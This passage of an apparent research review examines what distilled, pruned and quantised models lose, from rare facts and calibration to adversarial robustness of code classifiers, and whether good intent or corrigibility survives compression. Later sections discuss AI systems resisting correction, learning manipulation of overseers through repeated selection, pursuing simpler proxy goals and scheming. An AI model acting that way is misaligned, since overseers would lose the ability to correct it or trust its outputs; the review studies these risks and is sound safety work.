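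Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on 500 small puzzles. In each puzzle, the network received 100 random bits and had to determine whether a particular three of them contained an odd number of ones, without being told which three. Some puzzles came up far more often than others. Bigger networks solved more puzzles, roughly in order of frequency. The average loss fell smoothly as networks grew, but each puzzle went rather suddenly from unsolved to solved. Which puzzles a network of a given size learned depended partly on chance.

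The results were less clear-cut in language models. Prediction of most words or word parts that Michaud and colleagues examined improved at several model sizes, probably because several skills contributed. A behaviour that needs many skills could therefore get worse in stages as a student gets smaller.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a rival account, the "Domino" model, in which networks learn skills one after another, and some skills start to improve only when others are complete. It finds that the quanta model predicts well how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training.

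Skills also differ in how hard they are to learn, and a skill's difficulty changes as the network learns others. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) give each missing skill a priority equal to its frequency divided by its difficulty, given what the network has already learned. In their example, computing *x*⁸ is hard to learn directly but much easier for a network that can already square a number, since it only has to square three times.

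This priority closely resembles the loss saved per bit, and it supports the idea that a 1,000-bit rule can become a 10-bit rule. However, it concerns the order of learning, and its difficulty is not measured in bits. Networks also don't always reuse simpler features to learn more complex ones. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on pairs of tasks in which one could be built from the other. The networks learned the simpler task first when the two came up about equally often, but most learned the more complex task directly, as a shortcut, when it came up five times as often. Reuse is more likely for a rare safety rule that depends on a common feature, because frequent examples of that feature encourage the network to learn it first.

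### How frequent tasks overwrite rare ones

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test so far of how model size and rarity interact. In their toy setup, a student learns 32 tasks from a teacher and has room for a fixed number of features. They prove that the student achieves the lowest loss by keeping the features with the highest product of frequency and strength. Every feature takes up one dimension, so the rule doesn't need to account for differences in the space they use. Small students did worst on the rare tasks, although a student of that size could learn any one of the tasks if it were the only one.

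To see how this happens during training, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time and then presented many examples of it at once. Small students learned part of the task from each burst, then lost almost all of it while training on the frequent tasks. Large students had already learned the frequent tasks well, so those tasks caused only weak updates, and the students kept most of what they had learned about the rare task and added to it over many bursts.

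They then inserted two artificial tasks into the training text of real language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. One task was to compare tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was a form of addition. The frequency of these examples ranged from about 1,000 per training batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies, and they also gave correct answers for pairs they had not seen in training, so they had not just memorized answers.

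Huang and colleagues also found that loss on the task was higher when the same number of examples came in larger, less frequent groups. A small student might therefore learn less from a transfer set that bunches its few kidney patients together than from one that spreads them throughout.

Average frequency is therefore not quite enough to predict what a student keeps. Huang and colleagues did not test larger models or models trained for unusually long, and they think several explanations, including theirs, are probably true at once.

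### From rare facts to rare safety behaviour

Most of this evidence comes from models trained on text, and much of it concerns stored facts. A random birth date is an extreme case because nothing else the model knows can help predict it. But procedures can have thresholds too. Gu and colleagues found the same kind of sudden jumps in models taught to calculate the slope between two points, and the puzzles and artificial tasks also required a procedure.

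In a simple model of distillation with two possible answers, *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) proves that a low-capacity student learns only the part of its teacher's knowledge that it can represent, even when the transfer set covers more of it.

The extra information in soft targets can help a student recover memorised data it was never shown. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a teacher to memorise points with random labels from three classes. A student that saw the teacher's probabilities for 60% of the points got about half of the others right. A student that saw only the labels got about 30%, no better than guessing. When the teacher was a small transformer that had memorised sums, students given enough examples recovered all the sums they had not seen.

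So a student may pick up traces of a rare behaviour from inputs where the behaviour doesn't occur, which raises its effective frequency. However, the effect depended on the temperature, and these students had the same capacity as their teachers. A smaller student would still need capacity to store the extra information.

Soft targets can weaken the training signal for rare knowledge. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, trained students with 1 billion parameters. When a student started from scratch, moderate distillation improved both its reasoning and its recall of facts. When the student had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, distillation still improved its reasoning but left its recall worse than ordinary training did. By then, if the facts are ranked by the teacher's confidence, the student knew 67% of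 the top fifth and 5% of the bottom fifth. For most of the facts it had yet to learn, the teacher spread its probability over many answers. On the bottom fifth, distillation pushed the student towards the right answer about half as strongly as ordinary training did.

A teacher that is unsure whether to warn could weaken a safety rule in a similar way. Suppose a student without the rule gives the warning a probability of 0.01. Each time the rule applies, having learned it reduces the student's loss by 4.6 nats if the teacher gives the warning a probability of 1, but by only 1.6 nats if the teacher gives it 0.5. In the second case, the rule has to apply almost three times as often to have the same priority for the student's limited capacity.

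Students also lose facts for reasons other than limited capacity. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) gave students new random tables to learn, as well as a general skill, combining several look-ups in a new order. The students wrote their own answers and trained to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. They scored 79% on look-up orders that neither they nor their teachers had trained on, but only 13% on the new tables. Each student was the same size as its teacher, so a lack of parameters doesn't explain the difference.

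Tang and Yang had used reverse KL, which swaps teacher and student in the formula. It weights each possible answer by the student's probability, so training does little to raise the probability of a right answer that the student almost never gives. With forward KL, the usual direction, the students learned many more of the tables.

The skill in that experiment carried over to new cases, which is the main reason rare facts may be a poor guide to rare safety behaviour. A student can store one general rule instead of a separate entry for every case it covers. Suppose a 1,000-bit rule, "warn when the patient's body can't clear the drug", applies in 1,000 situations, each with a frequency of 10⁻⁶ and a saving of 10 nats. If the student stored each situation separately at 1,000 bits, none would reach the cut-off. Together they have a frequency of 10⁻³, so the general rule scores 10⁻⁵ per bit, twenty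 times the cut-off. The rule would exceed the cut-off if it covered more than fifty such situations.

Limited capacity may even favour general rules of this kind. *How much do language models memorize?* finds that once a dataset exceeds a model's capacity, the model stores less about individual examples, apparently because it replaces those details with more general knowledge. Good intent might also be a shared feature, though the capacity argument alone doesn't establish that.

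A student model is much more likely to lose an exception than a fact that follows from a general rule. A student that has learned to approve standard doses will be right about nearly every patient. But if a drug is dangerous for patients with weak kidneys, and this doesn't follow from anything else the student has learned, it has to store both when to depart from the rule and what to do instead. If it loses the exception, it will still apply the rule, and will probably approve the dangerous dose as confidently as a safe one.

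## What distilled and compressed models lose first

Engineers usually judge a student by a single score, such as test accuracy. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that such a score can't show whether the student kept the abilities that made its teacher reliable. Suppose a teacher and a student each handle 97 of 100 prescriptions correctly. The teacher's three errors are unnecessary warnings, while the student's are dangerous doses for patients with weak kidneys.

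Wang calls the usual inference the retention assumption. If *m* is the main score, *c* is some other ability, *T* is the teacher and *S* is the student, the assumption is that

*m*(*S*) ≈ *m*(*T*) implies *c*(*S*) ≈ *c*(*T*).

This doesn't follow, because a teacher and student can match on *m* and still differ by any amount in whatever *m* leaves out. A low imitation loss has the same weakness, since it covers only the outputs that engineers compared, on the inputs they used. Wang proposes checking whether an ability survived by measuring the average mismatch between teacher and student on inputs where that ability matters. For the kidney warning, these would be cases involving patients with weak kidneys.

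Wang sorts the possible losses into nine types.

| Type of loss | What a good main score may hide |
|---|---|
| Predictive distribution | Different probabilities for answers other than the first choice |
| Representation and relation | Different internal features, or different links between them |
| Capability boundary | Worse results on unusual inputs, under attack or for some groups |
| Privacy and memorisation | Leaks of the data behind the teacher or student |
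| Calibration and abstention | Unreliable confidence, or answers where the model should decline |
| Process and on-policy stability | Less checking of its own work and poorer recovery from its own errors |
| Grounding and provenance | Worse choice of evidence, or citations that don't support the answer |
| Safety boundary | Refusing too much or too little |
| Long tail and diversity | Missing rare cases and less varied output |

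The table is a checklist, and Wang doesn't claim that every student suffers all nine losses or that they occur in a particular order. Wang also labels 50 works by the kind of evidence they provide. Some mainly show what a student retained, and others show a loss that the main score missed. Wang concludes that researchers have tools to measure many of these losses but treat them as specialist topics. The 50 works are illustrations rather than a systematic sample, and Wang gives no tally, so we can't use them to estimate how often distillation papers overlook a loss. Some differences between student and teacher are improvements, such as when the student is less overconfident.

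### Robustness to harmless changes

One of Wang's main examples is *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code* (Awal, Rochan and Roy, 2025). The teachers were CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two models that analyse computer code. The tasks were to decide whether two pieces of code are equivalent and to spot security vulnerabilities. The students were much smaller, with one distillation method shrinking CodeBERT from 476 megabytes to 3. Even so, most students' accuracy was within 3 percentage points of their teacher's.

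Awal and colleagues then attacked the models using code that the models had classified correctly. The attacks renamed variables and other identifiers, which doesn't change what a program does, until the model's answer changed or the attack failed. On the equivalence task, one attack succeeded against the CodeBERT teacher 16.9% of the time and against one of its students 48.6% of the time. On unaltered code, the teacher's accuracy was 96.7% and the student's was 93.1%. The headline figure of a "285% greater performance drop" seems to refer to this comparison, but 285% is roughly the student's rate as a percentage of the teacher's. The student's rate is about 188% greater.

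The other headline figure, 62%, comes from a test without any attack. Awal and colleagues took the inputs on which the teacher was at least 90% confident and checked whether the student gave the same answer with at least 90% confidence. On the vulnerability task, one GraphCodeBERT student failed this check on 62% of those inputs, although its accuracy was only 1.5 points below the teacher's. On the equivalence task, no student failed on more than 4%. The teacher was wrong about nearly four in ten functions on the vulnerability task, so it was probably overconfident about some of them, and the student's lower confidence may have been more appropriate in part of the 62%.

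*Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks* found that minor edits, such as replacing parameter names with synonyms, made compressed models 440% more likely than the originals to misclassify equivalent code. The paper then introduced Morph, a distillation method that also trains students on harmlessly rewritten code. In most of the tests by Awal and colleagues, Morph's students were still easier to fool than their teachers, though there were exceptions. On the equivalence task, one attack succeeded against the GraphCodeBERT teacher 55.8% of the time and against a Morph student 43.6% of the time.

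These models are small classifiers, so the results may not carry over to large language models, but they do show that a student can lose robustness while its accuracy barely changes. One possible reason is that a small student depends more on variable names, which are a useful clue in ordinary code.

### Confidence and knowing when not to answer

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A student can become overconfident by copying an overconfident teacher. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher model had 74.5% average confidence and 44.7% accuracy. A student trained on its output probabilities had 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy.

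The teacher's internal activations contained better information than its answers did. A small network trained to read answers from those activations was 52% confident and 50.3% accurate. A student that learned from this network was 35.5% confident and 29.4% accurate, which made it better calibrated and slightly more accurate than the first student. A lack of capacity therefore can't fully explain the first student's overconfidence, which came at least partly from what it had copied.

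A student can also copy confidence that only the teacher has good reason for. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of distillation in which teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher gets extra help, such as an expert's demonstration. That help can make the teacher nearly certain, and the student learns to express the same certainty without the help.

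For the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, this training raised accuracy on science questions from 31% to 49% and average confidence from 90% to 97%. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore narrowed from 59 points to 48, although Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as worse overconfidence.

The damage was clearer on tasks that required the model to use software tools. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a correct answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. Distillation lowered this rate from 39.6% to 8.5% because the model became almost 100% confident in nearly everything, which made its confidence almost useless for finding its mistakes. The rate rose in two of the other three combinations of model and task and fell in the third, so distillation doesn't always have this effect.

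Zhang and colleagues largely closed the gap between the student's confidence and its accuracy by changing the confidence targets it was trained on. They ran the student several times on each question and used its success rate as the target. On the tool tasks, the gap fell from 32 points to almost zero. The student was the same size as before, so it already had enough capacity to report its confidence more accurately.

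Iterated amplification could create the same problem on a larger scale. An amplified system may express high confidence in an answer because it used a thousand assistants to reach it, and its student may learn to express the same confidence after one quick pass.

We know little about whether smaller students keep their teachers' calibration over long tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review of models that act over many steps, found few papers on this. It predicts that the gap between student and teacher calibration will widen in long tasks, because a student's small errors lead it into situations its teacher rarely encounters. A confidence estimate fitted to the teacher will also be too high in situations the teacher can handle and the student can't.

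There is even less evidence on abstention, or declining to answer when unsure. Wang lists it as something a student may lose, but the works Wang cites for this cover abstention in language models generally and don't measure how much of it a student keeps.

### Facts and information in the prompt

A language model can answer a question from facts stored in its parameters or from information in the prompt. Which ability declines more depends on how engineers shrink the model.

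Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025), in *Distilled Pretraining*, trained an 8-billion-parameter teacher on 1 trillion tokens, then trained 1-billion-parameter students on the same text, with and without distillation. The distilled student generally did better than the other on standard tests, including tests of factual recall. It did worse at finding a fact buried in a long text and at answering from a passage that contradicted what it had learned in training.

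Goyal and colleagues attribute the difference to how many good continuations a text has. Many words could follow "I work at", and the student learns from the teacher's probabilities which ones are plausible. When the task is to copy a word from earlier in the prompt, only one continuation is right. The training text already supplies that word, so the teacher's probabilities add no useful information, and they add noise if the teacher is imperfect.

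The same effect made the student's answers more varied, contrary to the idea that distillation reduces diversity. In a related experiment, distilled and ordinary students solved about the same share of school maths problems in a single attempt. With 16 attempts at each problem, the distilled student solved 27% and the ordinary one 23%.

Distillation that starts late in training can also slow the learning of facts, as He and colleagues found. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher, their distilled student scored 57.8% on school maths problems, compared with 40.4% for a student trained the ordinary way, but only 53.9% on trivia, compared with 56.7%. The trivia gap mostly closed after both students went through the usual final stages of training, partly because the ordinary student forgot more during them. With a 13-billion-parameter teacher, the distilled student ended up slightly ahead on trivia,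 at 54.1% to 53.3%.

Both studies compare a distilled student with an ordinary student of the same size. They show how distillation changes what a small model learns, but don't measure how much the student lost relative to its teacher.

Evidence about which abilities a model loses first as it shrinks comes from pruning, which removes weights from a trained network. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned six models with up to 33 billion parameters. They asked each model questions such as who wrote the novel *The Eagle Has Landed*, sometimes alone and sometimes with a passage containing the answer. For each kind of task, they measured how much they could prune before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

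| Task | Share of weights they could remove |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts without help | 30–40% |
| Answering from a passage in the prompt | 50–60% |
| Following a passage that contradicts a known fact | 70% |
| Learning a simple rule from examples in the prompt | 60% |

Separately trained models of different sizes showed the same pattern, so it isn't specific to pruning. The pattern also fits the argument about loss saved per bit, because a model can use one procedure for reading a passage on a huge number of questions, while each fact helps with only a few.

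Jin and colleagues compared larger and smaller models, while Goyal and colleagues held size constant and changed the training, so their results don't contradict each other, though they might seem to. A distilled student could show both effects, losing facts because it is small and some ability to copy from the prompt because of how it learned.

### Rare classes and groups

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, review work on knowledge that appears rarely in training text and conclude that common evaluation practices hide failures on it. Distillation can make these failures worse. Engineers often save only the teacher's most probable next tokens, to avoid storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) points out that when the correct token is a rare one outside the saved list, the student's target omits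 the right answer, which ordinary training would have included.

The clearest measurements of harm to particular classes come from older work on images. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) distilled a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes into another of the same size. The distilled student's accuracy was 0.4 points higher on average than that of a student trained only on the correct labels, but 2.6 points lower on the ten worst classes. In census data, distillation also raised average accuracy, by 3.1 points, but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

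Rarity alone did not predict which classes would lose accuracy. Lukasik and colleagues made some classes up to 100 times rarer than others in two smaller collections of photographs. In the collection with 100 classes, distillation raised average accuracy by 2.2 points but lowered accuracy on the worst class by 1.5. In the collection with 10 classes, it raised accuracy on the worst class by 4.4 points. Rare classes can still be easy to learn, and the harm seems to come largely from classes on which the teacher is confidently wrong, since the student copies those mistakes.

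Raising the distillation temperature can bring a student's accuracy on individual classes closer to its teacher's. In *What is Left After Distillation?* (2024), a small ImageNet student's accuracy differed significantly from its teacher's on 314 of the 1,000 classes at a temperature of 2, and on 193 at a temperature of 6. The student's overall accuracy was also slightly higher at 6.

Pruning can cause damage that is even more uneven and easy to miss. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ImageNet networks at each level of pruning and tested whether accuracy on each class had changed by more or less than the average. They also tested quantisation, which stores weights as less precise numbers.

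| Version of the network | Average accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.7% | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% of weights removed | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% of weights removed | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% of weights removed | 72.6% | 637 |
| Quantised to 8-bit whole numbers | 76.5% | 119 |

Hooker and colleagues found that removing half the weights lowered average accuracy by less than 1 point but changed the relative accuracy of 170 of 1,000 classes. Some of those classes improved, though the average loss was much larger than the average gain. The smallest counts of affected classes mean little, because at the 5% significance threshold they used, about 50 classes should pass the test by chance.

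*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* concludes that quantisation does less uneven harm than heavy pruning. This is true for networks of similar size. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of the standard 32 reduces their size to a quarter, and removing 70% of the weights, a similar reduction, affected three times as many classes as quantisation. At the same average accuracy, however, light pruning affected fewer classes than quantisation.

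Hooker and colleagues looked for images on which the networks' most common answer changed after pruning. Removing 90% of the weights changed that answer on about 10% of the test images. Many of these images were already hard for the original network, which was right on only 40% of a sample of them, compared with 77% of all test images. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. Some of the changed answers therefore reflect poor labels rather than lost knowledge.

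Under-represented groups also suffer when models are compressed. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) found in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* that pruning disproportionately damages under-represented features and can amplify existing bias. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) reports larger losses on rare and complex classes, and finds that pruned networks gradually lose the ability to recognise objects at unusual angles.

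Quantised language models show a less consistent pattern. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) measured social bias in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 after two kinds of quantisation. Age bias rose by 9.4 points with one and 10.6 with the other, while bias relating to race and gender together fell slightly with both. The paper also found that pruning could change the results for individual groups considerably while barely changing the overall bias score.

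Distillation can apparently repair some of the damage from pruning. *Model Compression Techniques in Biometrics Applications* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which pruning increased a network's bias and further training with distillation from the unpruned network partly removed it.

### What goes early and what tends to stay

Only Jin and colleagues directly compare when different abilities fail as a language model gets smaller. Most of the other experiments show that something changed while average accuracy stayed about the same, which is weaker evidence about which abilities fail first.

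| Ability or property | Method | What tends to happen | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on familiar tests | Distillation, moderate pruning, 8-bit quantisation | Stays | Strong |
| Robustness to harmless rewording of code | Distillation | Often goes early, but sometimes improves | Moderate; small code models only |
| Accuracy on the hardest classes | Distillation | Often falls, but rises on some easier tasks | Moderate; mostly images |
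| Accuracy on rare or complex classes | Pruning | Goes early | Strong for images |
| Treatment of particular groups | Quantisation | Shifts in both directions | Limited |
| Recall of facts | Pruning | Goes early | Strong; six language models |
| Recall of facts | Distillation | Improves or lags, depending on the stage of training | Moderate; compared with ordinary training |
| Use of information in the prompt | Pruning | Stays longer than facts | Strong; six language models |
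| Use of information in the prompt | Distillation | Can fall behind ordinary training | Limited; one main study |
| Variety of answers | Distillation | Can improve | Limited; one main study |
| Calibration | Distillation | Often poor, but depends heavily on the training target | Moderate; few tests with smaller students |
| Abstention | Distillation | Unknown | Very weak |

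## The argument that good intent survives better than competence

Competence includes factual recall, robustness and calibration. Christiano hopes that, under iterated amplification, a student can lose much of each and still try to do what its overseer (the person or system it answers to) wants.

In March 2017 he made this claim about "benign" students, but three months later he wrote that he should have argued for corrigibility instead. A corrigible system tends to accept correction and to help its overseer stay informed and in charge. Suppose a student has learned its overseer's long-term goals and accepts correction only because that serves those goals. If it learned the goals slightly wrong, it has a reason to resist correction, and the two become adversaries. A student that simply wants the overseer to stay in charge has no such reason, even if it understands the overseer's goals poorly.

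Christiano never laid out the argument step by step, but his posts from 2017 and 2018 suggest most of the following premises. He doesn't discuss loss weight, which the argument depends on when the student has limited capacity.

1. Good intent is cheap to store once the student has learned to model people.
2. It bears on most inputs, so it has a large loss weight.
3. Judging whether a plan misleads somebody is easier than devising a plan that does.
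4. Mistakes of competence do not turn into mistakes of intent.
5. A system that is only roughly corrigible wants its overseer to correct the remaining errors.

If a student model keeps the features that save the most loss per bit, then as it shrinks, the last features it loses are those that take few bits to store and have a large weight in the loss. The student's copy of good intent will probably be imperfect anyway, which is why the premises about deception, mistakes and correction matter.

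### Whether good intent is cheap to store

Christiano hoped, when estimating how much extra training his scheme would need, that the difficulty of learning to leave decisions to people "may not scale up linearly with the complexity of the underlying domain". For example, a prescription checker that starts to cover cancer drugs has to learn thousands of new facts about them. But it has to learn very little more about what its doctors want, because they still want to hear about doubts and make the final decision.

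Christiano's definition of intent also reduces what a student has to learn. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) describes an assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it was trying to do what that person wants. A student therefore needs to aim at whatever its overseer wants, and it can learn many of the specific wishes by asking. Christiano also argued that even a rough model of people is enough to predict that they want a robot to turn off when they press its off button and don't want it to lie to them. In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), a critique by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano compared the task to breeding an animal for docility, which is much easier than breeding it to care about one particular complicated thing.

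*You Are What You Eat* (2025), however, argues that implementing human values may take many contingent rules, edge cases and subtle moral distinctions. A pointer saves the student from storing them all, but the student still has to follow it. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, claims in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) that strong corrigibility requires working out human values in all but a few simple examples, and that this matters more as a system's decisions become more powerful and long-term. For example, a checker that has to keep a doctor informed can't report everything about a patient, so it has to judge which facts the doctor would care about.

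Christiano can answer that a badly chosen report is a mistake of competence. That seems right, but it narrows the premise. The part of good intent that takes little capacity to store is a crude core, such as obeying the off button, asking when in doubt and not lying. A small student might keep that core while losing the judgement needed to apply it well. Storing the core in little capacity also depends on the student already having a model of people. A student whose transfer set contains only doses and blood tests may have no model of the doctor for the pointer to refer to, so it would have to store both the model and the pointer.

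### How much loss good intent saves

Training favours good intent only on inputs where it leads to a different answer from some simpler alternative, even though good intent seems relevant to almost everything an assistant does. When somebody asks what time a train leaves, for example, a well-meaning assistant and one that wants a commission both give the right time.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent whose goal is to reach doors behaves the same in these mazes as one whose goal is to reach red things, so nothing in training favors the first goal. If the doors later turn blue, the agent might competently navigate to some other red object.

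The storage rule therefore has to compare good intent with its nearest rival. Let *d* be the fraction of transfer inputs on which the two give different answers, *s* the loss that the intended goal saves on each of those, and Δ*c* the extra bits that it takes to store. The student keeps the intended goal only if

(*d* × *s*) / Δ*c* > λ,

where λ is the cut-off for loss saved per bit. Take the earlier cut-off of 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats per bit and a saving of 10 nats each time. If the intended goal takes 1,000 more bits than its rival, the two have to disagree on at least one input in 20,000. If it takes only 10 more bits, one in two million is enough. The share of inputs on which good intent matters in some general sense doesn't appear in the formula at all.

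Engineers can raise *d* because they choose the transfer set. As Christiano pointed out in the 2018 comments, anyone training an AI to care about something would include situations where that goal diverges from other likely goals, or where nobody seems to be watching. This helps against rival goals that the engineers have thought of. But if a rival matches the intended goal on every input in the transfer set, *d* is still zero, and storing the intended goal rather than the rival doesn't lower the student's loss, however little capacity that takes.

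### Recognising deception and devising it

Christiano argues that predicting whether a described course of action would mislead somebody is easier than inventing a strategic deception. If so, a student that gets steadily weaker should lose the ability to deceive before the ability to recognise deception. Yudkowsky suspected that such judgements only seem easy to humans, but Christiano thought the comparison would hold for other minds too.

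But a student can mislead people without inventing anything. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), Armstrong imagines that the person in an amplified system asks many copies of the assistant for a plan and stops as soon as one looks good. Engineers then distill this process, so the next student learns to produce whatever wins approval fastest. Armstrong thinks a few more rounds could yield students that are extremely good at manipulating the person. The manipulative tactics would come from repeated selection, and each student would only have to reproduce what had worked.

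Recognising the problem may also be hard. Armstrong notes that people can manipulate others with strictly true statements, and that every summary of evidence may shift the reader's preferences a little. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube but also makes the computer's memory emit mobile phone signals. Checking that the program does nothing besides solve the cube is very hard, even though checking that it solves the cube is easy. He calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem.

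Christiano proposes "informed oversight" as a solution, in which a smarter system judges a weaker one's actions and can see some of how the weaker one reached them. In distillation, the teacher is a smarter system, but it is usually available only during training. Christiano also observed that a system gets better at predicting its overseer as it becomes smarter, which is discouraging for a student much weaker than its teacher.

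### "5 IQ points dumber"

The idea of exact imitation attracted Yudkowsky to Christiano's scheme. An exact copy of a well-meaning person would be as well-meaning as the original, with no hidden additions. But an exact copy is hard to make. Yudkowsky points out that building a Go program whose moves a scholar would mistake for those of the historical master Shusaku is harder than building one that beats him. If the copy is inexact, how fast its alignment degrades depends on how one measures its distance from the original.

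He thinks protection against hidden harms depends on what engineers know about the copy. If they know for certain that its only difference from the original is that it is "exactly like Paul Christiano but 5 IQ points dumber", he thinks they have a pretty good guarantee. If they know only that its outputs are numerically close to the original's, he expects the guarantee to disappear quickly, because a clever adversary can do a lot with small changes. If they know only that people can't tell the copy from a human, they have no protection against harms that people can't detect.

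The KL divergence that engineers minimise in distillation measures how far the student's outputs are from the teacher's. A low imitation loss therefore doesn't establish that the student has the same intentions as its teacher and is only slightly less capable. That would be true only if training happened to make the student fall short in competence rather than intent, for instance because good intent took little capacity to learn and had a large weight in the loss.

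Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible and said that his approach doesn't depend on it. Besides informed oversight, he relies on methods for improving worst-case behaviour. Engineers would look for situations where the student is especially likely to do something terrible, prove that it won't, or understand its internals well enough to see why it won't. He wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if somebody convinced him that either safeguard was impossible. With both in place, he would accept imitations that "mess up all over the place", as long as being much dumber didn't break their alignment.

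Christiano thinks this is possible because he attributes misalignment to "specific optimization pressures", such as training that rewards the wrong thing. A student that forgets a drug's maximum dose will make mistakes, but those mistakes don't serve any goal. One commenter objected that pressure towards misalignment obviously exists, since even ordinary employers have trouble with employees who pursue their own interests. Christiano answered that he aimed to remove the pressure and had never claimed to have done so. He named several sources of pressure that worried him, including patterns of thought that are good at spreading and so spread among the people in an amplified system.

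Limited capacity can itself give a model the wrong aim. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a network that can't represent its intended goal faithfully can be at best "approximately aligned". A student that wrongly believes its overseer likes apples has made a factual mistake, which it will correct when told that the overseer prefers oranges. But if the student's aim is slightly off, so that it tries to do what earns the overseer's praise, the same information may only help it earn more praise. Christiano's premise therefore can't hold for every mistake, and it depends on the further claim that small errors in the aim tend to correct themselves.

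### The broad basin of corrigibility

Christiano expects such correction because even a system with a rough idea of its overseer's preferences can know that the overseer wants that idea to become more accurate. It will then help to improve itself and try to build successors that share the overseer's preferences more closely than it does. Engineers would therefore only have to get close enough, since many slightly flawed starting points should lead towards the same good result, as water from anywhere in a wide basin runs to the bottom.

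Max Harms, in *CAST* (2024), agrees that a nearly corrigible system would probably help people to correct it, because corrigibility, unlike almost all other useful goals, does not protect itself from change. Christiano expects corrigibility to follow from training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences, since people prefer a system they can correct. Harms disagrees and thinks that engineers have to make corrigibility the system's sole target. Wei Dai, commenting on Armstrong's 2018 post, found the idea appealing but warned that the extra tolerance for error "may well be a mirage", and that corrigibility could be as hard to learn as values.

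The most detailed criticism is Jeremy Gillen's, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). Gillen imagines builders who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake, but have to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They find and fix leaks and drag on the lake. After that the tests reveal nothing more, and the builders succeed only if they can calculate how the ocean differs from the lake. AI engineers have no comparable theory of how a system will behave once it has learned much more, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals. A cooperative system doesn't solve the problem, because it also has to guess. And when engineers train a system against each bad behaviour they find, they can't tell whether they have removed the cause or only taught the system to pass the test.

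Gillen considers the replies that engineers could improve their tools for inspecting a network's internals, keep testing it throughout the changes, or read its written reasoning. He grants that every problem they catch improves the odds, but he expects the improvement to level off once they run out of visible problems, and he concludes that this path is almost certain to fail. He bases that estimate on imagining flaws that would pass every test and cause trouble later. He acknowledges that someone looking for such flaws may come up with too many implausible ones, or miss others through lack of imagination. He argues convincingly that a system's willingness to accept correction isn't enough, but gives weaker support for his estimate of how likely failure is.

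Distillation can make errors harder to correct, because the student may have lost the competence to notice its own. A finished student also doesn't retrain itself, so the corrections have to come from the engineers or the next amplified system. The student can contribute only what it still understands.

### Simpler goals that give the same answers

A rival goal is most dangerous if it is also simpler than the intended one. Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect simpler rivals in a mesa-optimizer, their term for a network that learns to search for actions that score well on some goal of its own.

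Limited capacity might encourage networks of this kind, because searching can be a compact way to behave well. Storing every turn of a long maze takes more room than storing a general method for solving mazes, so a network with little room might learn the method even if it sees only one maze. It then needs a goal to search for, and many wrong goals fit the training data as well as the right one. Hubinger and colleagues expect some of these wrong goals to usually be simpler than any goal that is right in all circumstances.

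A wrong goal can also save computation. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but they care directly about food, pain and company. A child who cared only about passing on its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A student model that has to answer in one pass is under similar pressure, because giving the answer the doctor usually accepts takes less computation than tracing how each answer affects the patient.

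Hubinger and colleagues argue that a large network can represent the intended goal more accurately but is also more likely to contain a mesa-optimizer, so they don't conclude that smaller networks are always worse. Limits on computation involve a similar trade-off because they discourage internal search but favour simple proxy goals in any network that does search.

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives one answer to the simplicity argument. If training favours simple patterns because real-world patterns tend to be simple, that reason doesn't apply as readily to goals, since goals aren't accurate or inaccurate descriptions of the world. The goal that engineers specify may also be quite simple. But this answer has less force for small students, because a student with little storage has to store everything compactly, including its goals, whatever the reason for a general preference for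 simplicity.

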